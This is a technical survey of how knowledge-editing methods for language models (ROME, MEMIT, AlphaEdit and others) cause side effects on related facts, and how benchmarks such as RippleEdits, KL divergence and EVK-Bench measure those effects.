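One sample in *Precise Localization of Memories* shows errors that the stricter measure can detect. The edit changed Jean Smart's profession in Llama 2 from actress to cello teacher. When asked for her birthplace, which is Seattle, the ROME-edited model named a town in the Czech Republic, and the MEMIT-edited model named one in Hungary. Neither model answered "cello teacher", so both answers could have counted as successes under the Relation Score, provided that Seattle stayed more probable than that phrase. As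 with Robert Millikan's medical education, the edited models seem to have made up biographical details to fit the new profession.

### Why one vector puts all of a subject's facts at risk

Editing one fact about a subject can change other facts about it because of how a language model recalls them. As the model reads "The Louvre", its feed-forward layers build a vector at the last token of the name. This vector carries many of the museum's attributes, such as its city, its architects and its age. The words after the name indicate which attribute the prompt is about. At the end of the prompt, attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, extract that attribute from the subject vector.

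ROME changes how the model builds the subject vector. It finds the key for the Louvre in one feed-forward layer and makes the layer return a new value for that key, chosen so that the model outputs "Rome". The key contains almost no information about the relation, because a language model reads from left to right. At the word "Louvre", its internal state is the same in "The Louvre is in" and "The Louvre was designed by". Words before the name can alter the key, but ROME averages the key over many different beginnings so that the edit works in all of them. Every prompt about the Louvre therefore retrieves something close to the new value, whichever relation the prompt is about.

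The new value would be harmless if it differed from the old one only in the part that later layers read as the location, but ROME doesn't require this. It searches for a value that makes "Rome" probable after the edited prompt, and the extra term that keeps the model describing the Louvre as a museum doesn't directly constrain what it says about the architects. Two edits to one subject also conflict because they change the same vector. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) introduced the term "same-subject editing" for this problem.

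Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 and, for each edit, checked one other fact about the same subject and one entirely unrelated fact. All four editors they tried, including ROME and AlphaEdit, preserved the same-subject facts less well than the unrelated ones.

The FINE-KED benchmark contains only questions about the edited subject, sorted by how close their relation is to the edited one. The easy level includes questions about a person's child or award, and the hard level includes questions about a country's capital or head of state. Unedited Llama 3 has a Relational Locality score of 80.9%. After ROME edits, the score is 56.8% on the easy questions and 47.8% on the hard ones. The score drops more for similar relations, but most of that drop also occurs for distant ones. This fits the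 view that the edit changes the subject's vector as a whole.

### Attention heads that over-weight the subject

Damage to the Louvre's vector can explain a wrong answer about its architects, but not why the model says that Obama was born in Rome, since Obama has a separate vector. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the Obama error in the attention heads.

Each attention head spreads a fixed total of weight over the earlier positions in the prompt and draws most from those with the most weight. ROME edits a feed-forward layer early in the network (layer 5 in GPT-J) and leaves the attention heads unchanged. But a head computes its weights from the vectors it reads, so a changed subject vector can receive more weight.

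Wang and colleagues ran an edited GPT-J on Distract Neighborhood prompts, saved its internal outputs and copied them into the original model, six layers at a time. Copying only the feed-forward outputs lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 4.59 percentage points, and copying only the attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74. The complete edit lowered it by 5.26. The two partial effects overlap because attention heads pass on information from the feed-forward layers.

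They also measured how far the attention weights moved after each edit, which they called attention drift. Drift correlated with the probability of the wrong new object, at 0.49 on Distract Neighborhood prompts and 0.62 on Relation prompts. Drift on the subject's last token predicted the errors better than drift on all the other tokens. The distance the subject's vector moved was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31.

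A correlation can't show that the drift causes the errors, so they also ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle and upper layers. This cut the probability of the new object by 54.0% on one of the two tasks and by 89.6% on the other, which is strong evidence that the drift causes much of the failure, at least for ROME on GPT-J.

The heads probably drift because the search for the new value can easily raise the probability of "Rome" by increasing their attention to the subject, and nothing in ROME's objective discourages this. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits while preventing the search from using the attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 0.95. For these, specificity on Distract Neighborhood prompts rose from 16.0 to 40.3, compared with 56.0 for the unedited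 model. Specificity also rose for the other half, but their success rate fell from 98.4% to 71.4%, so some facts seem hard to install without increasing attention to the subject.

### How much the remedies recover

Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design an extra training term, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). While the editor searches for the new value, SADR penalizes a head's attention drift only if the head puts more weight on the subject's last token than any head in the same layer did in the original model. Penalizing all heads worked less well.

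On GPT-J with ROME, SADR raised the Distract Neighborhood Score from 30.4 to 49.4, recovering 60% of the drop caused by the edit. It raised the Relation Score from 11.9 to 27.8, recovering only 23%. This difference makes sense because answering a question about another subject requires the heads to attend less to the edited one, while answering a question about the edited subject itself, such as the Eiffel Tower's color, requires them to attend to it. If the edit has overwritten the color in the subject's vector, better attention can't restore it. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the modest gain.

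They describe the drawback as small because success on paraphrases fell only from 99.6% to 96.4%. But a paraphrase counts as a success if the new object is more probable than the original one, and the new object's average probability on paraphrases fell from 76.9% to 53.7%. Part of the gain in specificity therefore comes from a weaker edit.

DiKE, the editor that Zhang and colleagues built, works on the subject's vector instead. They trained a small network to split the vector into two parts, one for the fact to be edited and one for everything else about the subject, and a second network to put the parts back together. Training happens once, on subjects that hardly overlap with those in the tests. To make an edit, DiKE changes only the first part and adds a requirement that the second stay the same. The resulting weight change is a modified version of MEMIT's:

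$$\hat{W} = W + (W_3^{\top} W_3 + I)^{-1}\, \Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$$

$W$ and $\hat{W}$ are the layer's weights before and after the edit, $\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}}$ is the change MEMIT would make, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $W_3$ is a learned matrix that picks out the part of the subject's vector that should stay unchanged. If $W_3$ scales a direction of that vector by a factor $\sigma$, the formula divides MEMIT's change in that direction by $1 + \sigma^2$. For example, $\sigma = 0$ leaves the change intact, and $\sigma = 3$ reduces it to a tenth.

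On Llama 3, this raised Relational Locality from MEMIT's 61.5% to 70.6%, and 99.1% of the edits succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of giving ROME and MEMIT several other facts about the subject to preserve during each edit. This raised ROME's score from 53.0% to 62.3% and MEMIT's to 66.3%, but someone has to supply those facts for every edit.

Pan and colleagues traced the problem to which parts of the model a method edits. In their example, an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and the edited model then also names Los Angeles as the previous host city. They argue that ROME and MEMIT respond mainly to the subject and little to the relation. Their method, FiNE, picks about 20 neurons for each fact and changes only those. It scores each neuron by how active it is at the end of the prompt and how strongly it pushes the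 model toward the original object. At that point in the prompt, the model has processed both the subject and the relation, so the choice of neurons can depend on both.

FiNE reached a Relation Specificity Accuracy of 84.2% on GPT-J, compared with 37.4% for ROME and 53.2% for MEMIT. Its edits changed about 80,000 weights, while ROME's changed tens of millions. When the researchers replaced the selected neurons with random ones, specificity on GPT-J hardly changed, at 85.0%, but the success rate fell from 99.8% to 85.6%. It therefore seems that choosing the right neurons matters more for whether the edit succeeds, and that much of the specificity comes from changing so few weights. FiNE's text is also more repetitive than ROME's, with a fluency score of 545.7 on GPT-J compared with 600.0.

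All three remedies have results for Llama 3 8B, so they can be compared by how much of MEMIT's damage to other facts about the edited subject they avoid.

| Remedy | Test | Unedited | MEMIT | Remedy | Share of MEMIT's loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADR, added to MEMIT | Relation Score | 92.7 | 17.4 | 35.4 | 24% |
| DiKE | Relational Locality | 80.9 | 61.5 | 70.6 | 47% |
| FiNE | Relation Specificity Accuracy | 100 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 84% |

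The last column is only a rough guide because each group used its own questions and scoring. None of the remedies fully restores the model's unedited performance, even after a single edit.

### The part of the complement that contains the subject

Prompts that contain the edited subject make up a tiny share of the complement, but the evidence so far suggests that they are the most vulnerable to side effects. Editors that limit their changes on a sample of Wikipedia text don't solve this, because few passages in the sample will mention the Louvre, and the edit has to change what the layer returns for the Louvre's key anyway. AlphaEdit, which avoids directions that a large sample of other facts uses, still lowered Llama 3's Relational Locality by 15 points.

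Standard neighborhood prompts can't reveal damage to the edited subject's other facts. On GPT-J, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and DiKE all have Neighborhood Scores between 79.2 and 79.3, but their Relational Locality is 59.7%, 57.2% and 71.3%, respectively. The two kinds of test can also rank editors differently. On Llama 3, ROME has a much higher Neighborhood Score than fine-tuning (77.3 against 7.0), but fine-tuning does better on questions about the edited subject (62.8% against 53.0%). Fine-tuning seems to attach the new object to the relation, which harms other subjects, while ROME attaches it to the subject, which harms the subject's other facts.

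Many papers still test specificity only on other subjects. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) defines it that way. After an edit to Tim Cook's employer, for example, the test question is about Kevan Parekh's employer.

Testing only the edited subject can miss side effects on other subjects. In the benchmark that Pan and colleagues used, at most 0.9% of the locality questions in any of the three datasets are about other subjects, so FiNE's results give little evidence about neighbors. For an edit to the citizenship of the Indian actress Pooja Hegde, the neurons FiNE selected in GPT-J promote words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India". The model may well use the same neurons for other Indian citizens, which is a reason to test neighbors too.

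## Tests of facts that follow from the edited one

The tests described so far treat the model's old answer as the right one, but some facts near the edit should change with it. When Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami, the league he played in and the country he lived in changed, but his birthplace did not. A model edited to put him at Inter Miami should give a new league and the old birthplace. A test that counts every change as damage, as KL divergence does, would penalize the model for giving the right league and favor one that put Messi at Inter Miami but kept him in the French league.

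### RippleEdits

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) gave the name "ripple effect" to the further changes that an edit implies. Other researchers use the term for unwanted damage, as in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024). RippleEdits, the benchmark from the 2023 paper, has 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 test questions each, covering both facts that should change and facts that should stay the same. The table shows the six kinds of question for an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince.

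| Criterion | Example | The model's answer should |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | change, to include Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | change, to include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | change, because Prince founded it |
| Subject Aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | change, because this is Prince's full name |
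| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | stay (Tyka Nelson) |
| Relation Specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | stay |

Cohen and colleagues decided by hand which facts an edit should change and which should stay the same. For each of 54 relations, they listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a rule for working out each new answer. For example, if an edit changes someone's mother, the siblings must change too, and under the rule the new siblings are the new mother's other children. The researchers treated any fact about the subject whose relation was not on the list as one that should stay the same. They limited the questions to facts at most two steps from the edit and wrote that it is unclear how a program could decide which facts an edit should affect.

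The scores cover only successful edits and questions for which the model gave the original answer before the edit, so accuracy on the facts that should stay was 100% before editing. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of the Relation Specificity questions correctly. It also often failed to update facts that follow from the edit, scoring 26.5% on Logical Generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Across models and the three weight editors, average accuracy over all six criteria was between 38% and 66%.

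Cohen and colleagues got better results by leaving the weights unchanged and putting a sentence with the new fact, beginning "Imagine that", in front of each question. On LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The new fact lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt.

Of 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave on RippleEdits after being edited with ROME, 20.5% were the old answer, so the edit had failed to spread. Another 34.5% gave a wrong object or unrelated text. In the other 45%, the model declined to answer, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery". RippleEdits counts all three as errors, though declining may sometimes be the sensible response.

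### What an edit request leaves open

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) compare model editing with belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new. They argue that an edit request doesn't give enough information to determine what else the model should believe afterwards.

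The conclusions that should follow from a new fact depend partly on the reviser's background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. Seeing a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black, because it is one more non-black thing that turned out not to be a raven. If every raven seen so far was black and the apple was the last unseen object in the world, it settles the question. If billions of objects are still unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. To judge how well a language model has revised its beliefs, a tester would have to know its background beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked them.

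These tests also need a way of choosing among the situations that fit the new fact. If the new fact is that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and it is unclear what probability the model should give to "Obama is American". Some edits are so strange that nobody can list their consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

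Finally, a typical edit request pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no context, such as a source, evidence or conversation. A person would revise their beliefs very differently after reading this in a newspaper than after reading it in a novel.

An example from the RippleEdits paper can test this argument. Cohen and colleagues write that changing Rome's country from Italy to France would also change the Colosseum's country and the language spoken in Rome. The request (Rome, country, France) is consistent with at least two histories of how Rome came to be in France.

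| Question | France annexed Rome last year | Rome has been French for centuries |
|---|---|---|
| In which country is the Colosseum? | France | France |
| What language do most people in Rome speak? | Italian | probably French |
| What is the capital of Italy? | some other city | some other city |
| Which emperor began building the Colosseum? | Vespasian | Vespasian |

An edit that places Rome in France could imply either a recent annexation or a longer French history. In both cases, the Colosseum is now in France and Vespasian is still its builder. The language spoken in Rome depends on which history the model assumes, so a benchmark that requires "French" marks a model wrong for assuming an annexation, and one that requires "Italian" marks it wrong for assuming the longer history. Rome is no longer Italy's capital in either case, but the request gives no basis for choosing a new one, so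 "unknown" is a reasonable reply.

The argument is therefore strongest for false edits, which much of the field relies on, and for edits that only deny something. For example, Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. The argument is weaker for true updates, because their consequences, such as Messi's new league, can be looked up. Half of the edits in RippleEdits are facts that had recently been added to or changed in Wikidata, so a tester can check most of their expected answers against the record.

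### Deciding the consequences in advance

A benchmark builder can argue that it is enough to list in advance which consequences count and score models against that list, without a theory of rational belief. RippleEdits does this with hand-written rules. Some of these rules hold whatever else is true. For example, if one person is another's sibling, the second is also the first's sibling.

Hase and colleagues themselves took this approach further by inventing a world whose rules they controlled. They generated sentences about 100,000 facts, based on Wikidata, in which some properties made others more likely. For instance, where people studied affected their occupation. They trained a small language model with 83 million weights on these sentences. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which counts how often each fact appears and calculates how probable every other fact should be. For a person's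 occupation, the calculation is

$$P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{person}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school}) \; P(\text{school} \mid \text{person})$$

One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, from a school listed as "scions" to San Salvador University. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the old school's alumni and 60% of the new one's are politicians. If the edit raises the probability of the new school from 0.05 to 0.95 and lowers that of the old school from 0.95 to 0.05, the probability that Coates is a politician should rise from 0.125 to 0.575. The calculation treats the edit as a set number of extra observations, which fixes the strength of the evidence in advance. In the actual experiment, her most probable occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but in the edited language model it didn't.

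This was typical. Among edits that should have changed the most probable answer to a dependent question, the edited model gave the new fact 100% of the time and the right dependent answer 1% of the time. It would have done about as well on the dependent questions by keeping its old answers. Its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed, so these edits would have scored very well on a neighborhood test. Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method, a light form of fine-tuning, and acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

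The reply works, but a high score then means that the model matches the world the benchmark's builders chose, and they could have chosen another. Hase and colleagues concede that many design choices go into deciding which Bayesian model a language model should match. For false edits to real facts, a benchmark can avoid most of the arbitrariness by scoring only questions that have the same answer in every plausible history, like those about the Colosseum.

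### Failing to spread and leaking at once

On RippleEdits, ROME's edits didn't reach facts that should have changed and damaged facts that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, from June 2026, treats these failures as one problem. The study tested five editing methods on GPT-J and listed, for each edit, which facts should change and which should stay the same. On average, the edits produced the new answers for 62.5% of the facts that should change and overwrote 64.7% of those that should stay the same. AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect other facts, overwrote the most, at 71.2%.

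The failures are linked because an edit affects facts with similar keys in similar ways, whether or not they should change. The researchers found that facts that should stay the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Facts that should change were updated most reliably when their keys were moderately close. When the keys were very close but the new answers differed, a single weight matrix had trouble producing both answers. These are correlations across edits, and the researchers did not vary closeness experimentally.

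Their editor, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans all the changes together before touching the weights. For an edit that makes Trump the US president instead of Biden, it first lists dependent facts to update, such as the First Lady. The rules for this come from *ChainEdit* (2025), a method that mines them from Wikidata. It also lists facts to keep, such as the capital. JNO then searches for a target vector $v_i$ for the edit and for each dependent fact, where $v_i$ is what the edited layer should return for the key $k_i$. It minimizes

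$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - W k_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

The first sum is small when each target produces its new object $o_i^*$. The second penalizes moving a target away from the layer's current output, $W k_i$, more heavily when $d_i$ is high, meaning that $k_i$ is close to the key of a fact that should not change. The third keeps the targets of two dependent facts close when their keys are close ($s_{ij}$ is high), because a matrix can't send nearly identical inputs to very different outputs without a large change. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three sums.

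A gate then checks the plan and cancels the edit if the target for the requested fact, or the targets for two or more dependent facts, give the new object too little probability. The cutoff is equivalent to about 25% per token. Otherwise, an AlphaEdit-style update changes the weights. The table gives results for 839 RippleEdits edits to Llama 3 8B, made ten at a time. The second column gives the best score among the earlier editors for each row. Those editors received the same lists of neighboring facts.

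| Measure | Best earlier editor | JNO, no gate | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization (should change) | 63.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Compositionality I and II (should change) | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Subject Aliasing (should change) | 68.5 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation Specificity (should stay) | 58.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Preservation (should stay) | 49.7 | 57.2 | 63.8 |
| Success on the edit itself | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

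JNO improves both Relation Specificity and Logical Generalization, which supports planning for them together. Removing the second sum from the formula lowered Relation Specificity by 16.3 points, and removing the third lowered Logical Generalization by 10.9. But the model still gets more than a quarter of the Relation Specificity questions wrong. Much of the gain also comes from the gate. Without it, JNO's lead on Logical Generalization shrinks from 9.0 points to 3.3, and its lead on Subject Aliasing disappears.

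The gate rejected only 31 of the 839 requests, and the scores in the table include those 31. Its effect is probably large because each batch of edits starts from the model that the previous batch left behind, so canceling one bad edit also protects later edits. The gate rejected 5.9% of requests for subjects with only one request in the test and 2.0% for subjects with more than five. It also rejected requests about place of death, gender and citizenship more often than average, but these differences rest on two to five rejections each.

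The gate checks whether the planned vectors produce the planned words, but not whether the plan is right. Its test has no term for the facts that should stay unchanged. If a rule wrongly listed a fact as dependent, a well-formed plan to change it would pass. A language model audited samples of the lists and judged that, in RippleEdits, 95.1% of the dependent facts and 96.8% of the facts to keep were correctly placed. Replacing 30% of the listed facts with facts from other requests lowered Logical Generalization from 72.1 to 64.8 and Relation Specificity from 72.4 to 63.9.

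Sorting facts into the two lists requires attention to their meaning. In one published example, an edit changes the basketball player LeBron James's team from the Cleveland Cavaliers to the Los Angeles Lakers. His team's home arena should change, but the team that drafted him should remain the Cavaliers. After a ROME edit, the model still gave the old arena and wrongly gave the Lakers as the team that drafted him.

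### Predicting which facts will move

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) try to predict which facts an edit will affect before the edit is made. Their method, CLaRE, runs a prompt for each fact through the unedited model and saves the internal vector at the last token of the subject's name, from one layer in the first half of the network. The score for two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A high score suggests that editing one fact will disturb the other.

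To test this, Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how far the edit moved the model's raw output scores on the other. Across five editors and three models, the rank correlation between CLaRE's score and this shift was between 0.80 and 0.92. GradSim, an older method based on gradients, reached 0.39 to 0.69 and was slower. These correlations may overstate how well CLaRE predicts the shift, because the pairs were chosen to cover a wide range of shifts, and a random sample would probably contain fewer large ones. A second analysis in the paper, described as using the same pairs, found correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3.

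Many of the predicted effects are on facts about a different subject. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen has a score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in Baser and colleagues' collection. They suggest protecting such closely linked facts during an edit, but they haven't built an editor that does so, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

Even a perfect version of CLaRE would predict only how much an answer will change, not whether it should. Suppose the prompts for Messi's league and Messi's birthplace both begin with his name. The model's internal vector at the end of "Messi" is then the same in both, so CLaRE gives the two facts the same score for an edit to his club, even though only the league should change. Someone has to decide from the meaning of the facts which answers should change before a measured change can count as evidence of damage.

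## Comparing the model's full output before and after an edit

When an edit should leave an answer unchanged, the original model's output is the standard. A tester can run the original and edited models on the same prompt and compare all the probabilities they give, without knowing the right answer.

### A change that the neighborhood test misses

Suppose an edit changes the city a model gives for the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and we then use a neighborhood prompt to test which city it gives for the Musée d'Orsay. The table gives invented probabilities for the next word, and the last column shows what each word adds to the KL divergence.

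| Next word | Original model | Edited model | Term in the KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.173 |
| Lyon | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.208 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.242 |

Paris is still more probable than Rome, so the prompt passes the neighborhood test. The KL divergence is about 0.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The largest contribution comes from Lyon, which the neighborhood test doesn't measure. Rome's own term is negative because its probability rose, which makes the logarithm of 0.10/0.40 negative. Rome's fourfold rise therefore increases the total only by taking probability from Paris and Lyon.

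### Three objections to scoring answers

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues argued that tests based on a dataset's answers partly measure things unrelated to the edit. They named three problems and checked how often each occurs in the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

One problem is that the dataset's answer may differ from the model's. Llama's answers differed from the dataset's on two-thirds of zsRE questions. On Multi-CounterFact, a version of CounterFact for making many edits at once, they matched 51% of the time. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether the answers matched.

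A single string also can't stand for every correct answer. "MIT" fails a test that expects "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Llama scored only 0.5% under strict matching, which accepts only the exact string, on the zsRE questions where the judge had already found that it agreed with the dataset. A model tuned for conversation tends to reply in sentences, which probably explains most of the low score. On Multi-CounterFact, whose prompts are unfinished statements, the same kind of check gave 35.7%.

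The third problem is that some phrases are likely regardless of the question. On Multi-CounterFact, the unedited model preferred the original object to the false one for 97.6% of the facts it got right, but also for 81.2% of the facts it got wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the second figure to habits of language. Partial knowledge could also explain it, since a model that names the wrong Turkish city may still give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow. Either way, a neighborhood test will usually count the facts it got wrong as preserved, even though the model never gave the original answer.

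### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues therefore compare the edited model only with the original one. KL divergence has no upper limit and its values mean little to most people, so they add a percentage called top-k overlap. Let $S_k(q)$ be the $k$ tokens that the original model finds most probable after prompt $q$, and $S_k^*(q)$ the same set for the edited model. Then

$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q) \cap S_k^*(q)|}{k}$$

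In the Musée d'Orsay example, top-1 overlap is 100% because both models rank Paris first. Top-2 overlap is 50% because Rome replaces Lyon in second place after the edit. Liu and colleagues call both measures "ground-truth-free" because neither needs a reference answer.

Top-10 overlap ignores how large the probabilities are. If the original model gives Paris 0.99, the other nine words in its top ten share at most 0.01, and a tiny change can replace some of them. The overlap would fall although no user would notice a difference, while KL would stay near zero. Conversely, Paris could drop from 0.9 to 0.4 without any word leaving the top ten, which would leave the overlap unchanged.

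### Weakening MEMIT's protection of other facts

To compare the measures, Liu and colleagues needed edits whose side effects differed in a known way, so they varied MEMIT's preservation weight. This constant, normally $1.5 \times 10^4$, sets how heavily MEMIT penalizes changes for a sample of other facts. The researchers made 2,000 Multi-CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch and repeated this with five different weights.

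| Preservation weight | Neighborhood Score | KL | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $1.5 \times 10^6$ | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| $1.5 \times 10^5$ | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| $1.5 \times 10^4$ | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| $1.5 \times 10^3$ | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| $1.5 \times 10^2$ | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

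With the weakest protection, the model's most probable next token changed on about a quarter of the prompts. But the Neighborhood Score was only 2.2 points below the unedited model's, so that score alone could suggest the edit had almost no side effects.

On zsRE, the answer-based scores rose. With the standard weight, accuracy under teacher forcing rose from 38.5% to 43.4% and strict matching from 0.2% to 5.2%, although the top next token stayed the same on only 43.6% of the questions. The 2,000 edits probably taught the model to reply with a bare name instead of a sentence. If so, some of the change in KL on this dataset comes from a change of style, which KL can't distinguish from lost facts.

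Liu and colleagues also report that answer-based scores correlate only weakly with the strength of the protection. They measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Strict matching on Multi-CounterFact reached 0.20, but the Neighborhood Score reached 0.87. The Neighborhood Score put the settings in nearly the right order, although its value barely changed across them.

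The change in Neighborhood Score also depends on the model. The same sweep lowered the score from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL. KL reached 1.39 and 1.12 on those two models, compared with 0.55 on Llama, so the score does seem to fall once the damage is large enough.

### Do the measures rank editors consistently?

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on Llama. MEMIT and AlphaEdit had almost the same Neighborhood Score (87.7 and 87.2), but MEMIT changed the model's output less, with a KL of 0.43 against 0.63 and a top-1 overlap of 76.8% against 71.2%. On zsRE, AlphaEdit had higher accuracy under teacher forcing (45.3% against 43.3%), but its KL was again worse (0.92 against 0.59). They conclude that AlphaEdit protects other facts only approximately.

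An editor that causes many side effects on one dataset should usually cause many on another. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked the ten editors on both datasets and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The average τ was 0.10 for the answer-based scores, 0.82 for KL and top-k overlap, and 0.93 for efficacy and generalization. KL and top-k overlap also had a higher τ than the answer-based scores on GPT-2 XL (0.62 against 0.11) and Qwen (0.72 against −0.18).

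Part of this gap comes from the setup. zsRE has no false objects, so it can't produce a Neighborhood Score, and half of the 0.10 comes from comparing that score on one dataset with teacher-forced accuracy on the other. Strict matching, which is the same test on both datasets, reached only 0.28. Consistent rankings also don't prove that a measure is right. WISE had the highest top-1 overlap on Multi-CounterFact, 97.7%, partly because its edits often didn't install the new facts. They raised efficacy only from 7.6% to 18.0%.

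The measures also compare the output only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. If an edit had the side effect of changing someone's employer from the University of Oxford to the University of Glasgow, the answer could begin with "University" both before and after. KL and top-k overlap at that position might then show almost no difference. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the test simple.

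The way they evaluate the measures is also weak. They judge each measure by whether it follows the size of MEMIT's own penalty, which they acknowledge doesn't fully determine specificity. Agreement isn't automatic, because the penalty applies to a background sample and the measures use the test prompts. But with only five settings and the unedited model to rank, almost any quantity that grows with the size of the weight change would get a perfect score.

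### Testing points between prompts

KL and top-k overlap remove the need for answers, but someone still has to supply the prompts. A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, tried to test a whole region around each edit instead of a list of sentences. Their benchmark, EVK-Bench (short for embedding-virtualized knowledge), appeared in February 2026. It relies on the fact that a model converts each token of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. The test has four steps:

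1. Take a CounterFact prompt, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and look up its embeddings.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every number in the embeddings of the subject, the relation words or the whole prompt.
3. Run the original and the edited model on the same noisy embeddings.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two models' internal vectors at the last position.

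Embedding Stability is the average similarity multiplied by 100. The benchmark has 6,000 noisy points made from 2,000 prompts, and the points did not need written questions. Text Stability is the same similarity measured on 5,000 ordinary CounterFact prompts about related subjects, which appear to be subjects that already have the new object. For the edit that changes Darrieux's mother tongue to English, for example, CounterFact's list includes George Orwell. Such prompts would cover the case of the Colosseum after the Louvre edit, which the neighborhood prompts leave out.

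The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit and MEMIT made the edits in batches of 100, and ROME made them one at a time.

| Editor | Neighborhood Score | Embedding Stability | Text Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama 3 | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| AlphaEdit with EVK-Align | 80.0 | 84.4 | 74.7 |

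Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that editors with success rates above 90% have stability scores below 90, and infer that conventional benchmarks overestimate the editors. This comparison is weak because a success rate and a cosine similarity have no common scale. Comparing the noisy points with the Neighborhood Score is more useful, and shows that they add little. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, Embedding Stability ranks the five existing editors in the same order as the Neighborhood Score. On Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit are within half a point of each other on Embedding Stability but seven points apart on the Neighborhood Score.

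AlphaEdit does better than MEMIT here, but the two nearly tied when Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a single batch. AlphaEdit is meant for long sequences of edits, so the single batch may have hidden its advantage.

### Training on noisy prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues also used noisy points to improve the editing itself. Their extra training term, EVK-Align, applies while an editor searches for the vector that will produce the new object. With $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_N$ for noisy copies of the edited prompt, the search minimizes

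$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_i) \,\|\, P^*(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_i)\big)$$

The first term is small when the edit succeeds, and the second is small when the model's output on the noisy copies stays as it was. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two. Adding EVK-Align to AlphaEdit on Llama 3 raised the Neighborhood Score by 2.8 points and Embedding Stability by 1.1. Edit success stayed at about 99%, and generalization fell from 91.8% to 90.4%.

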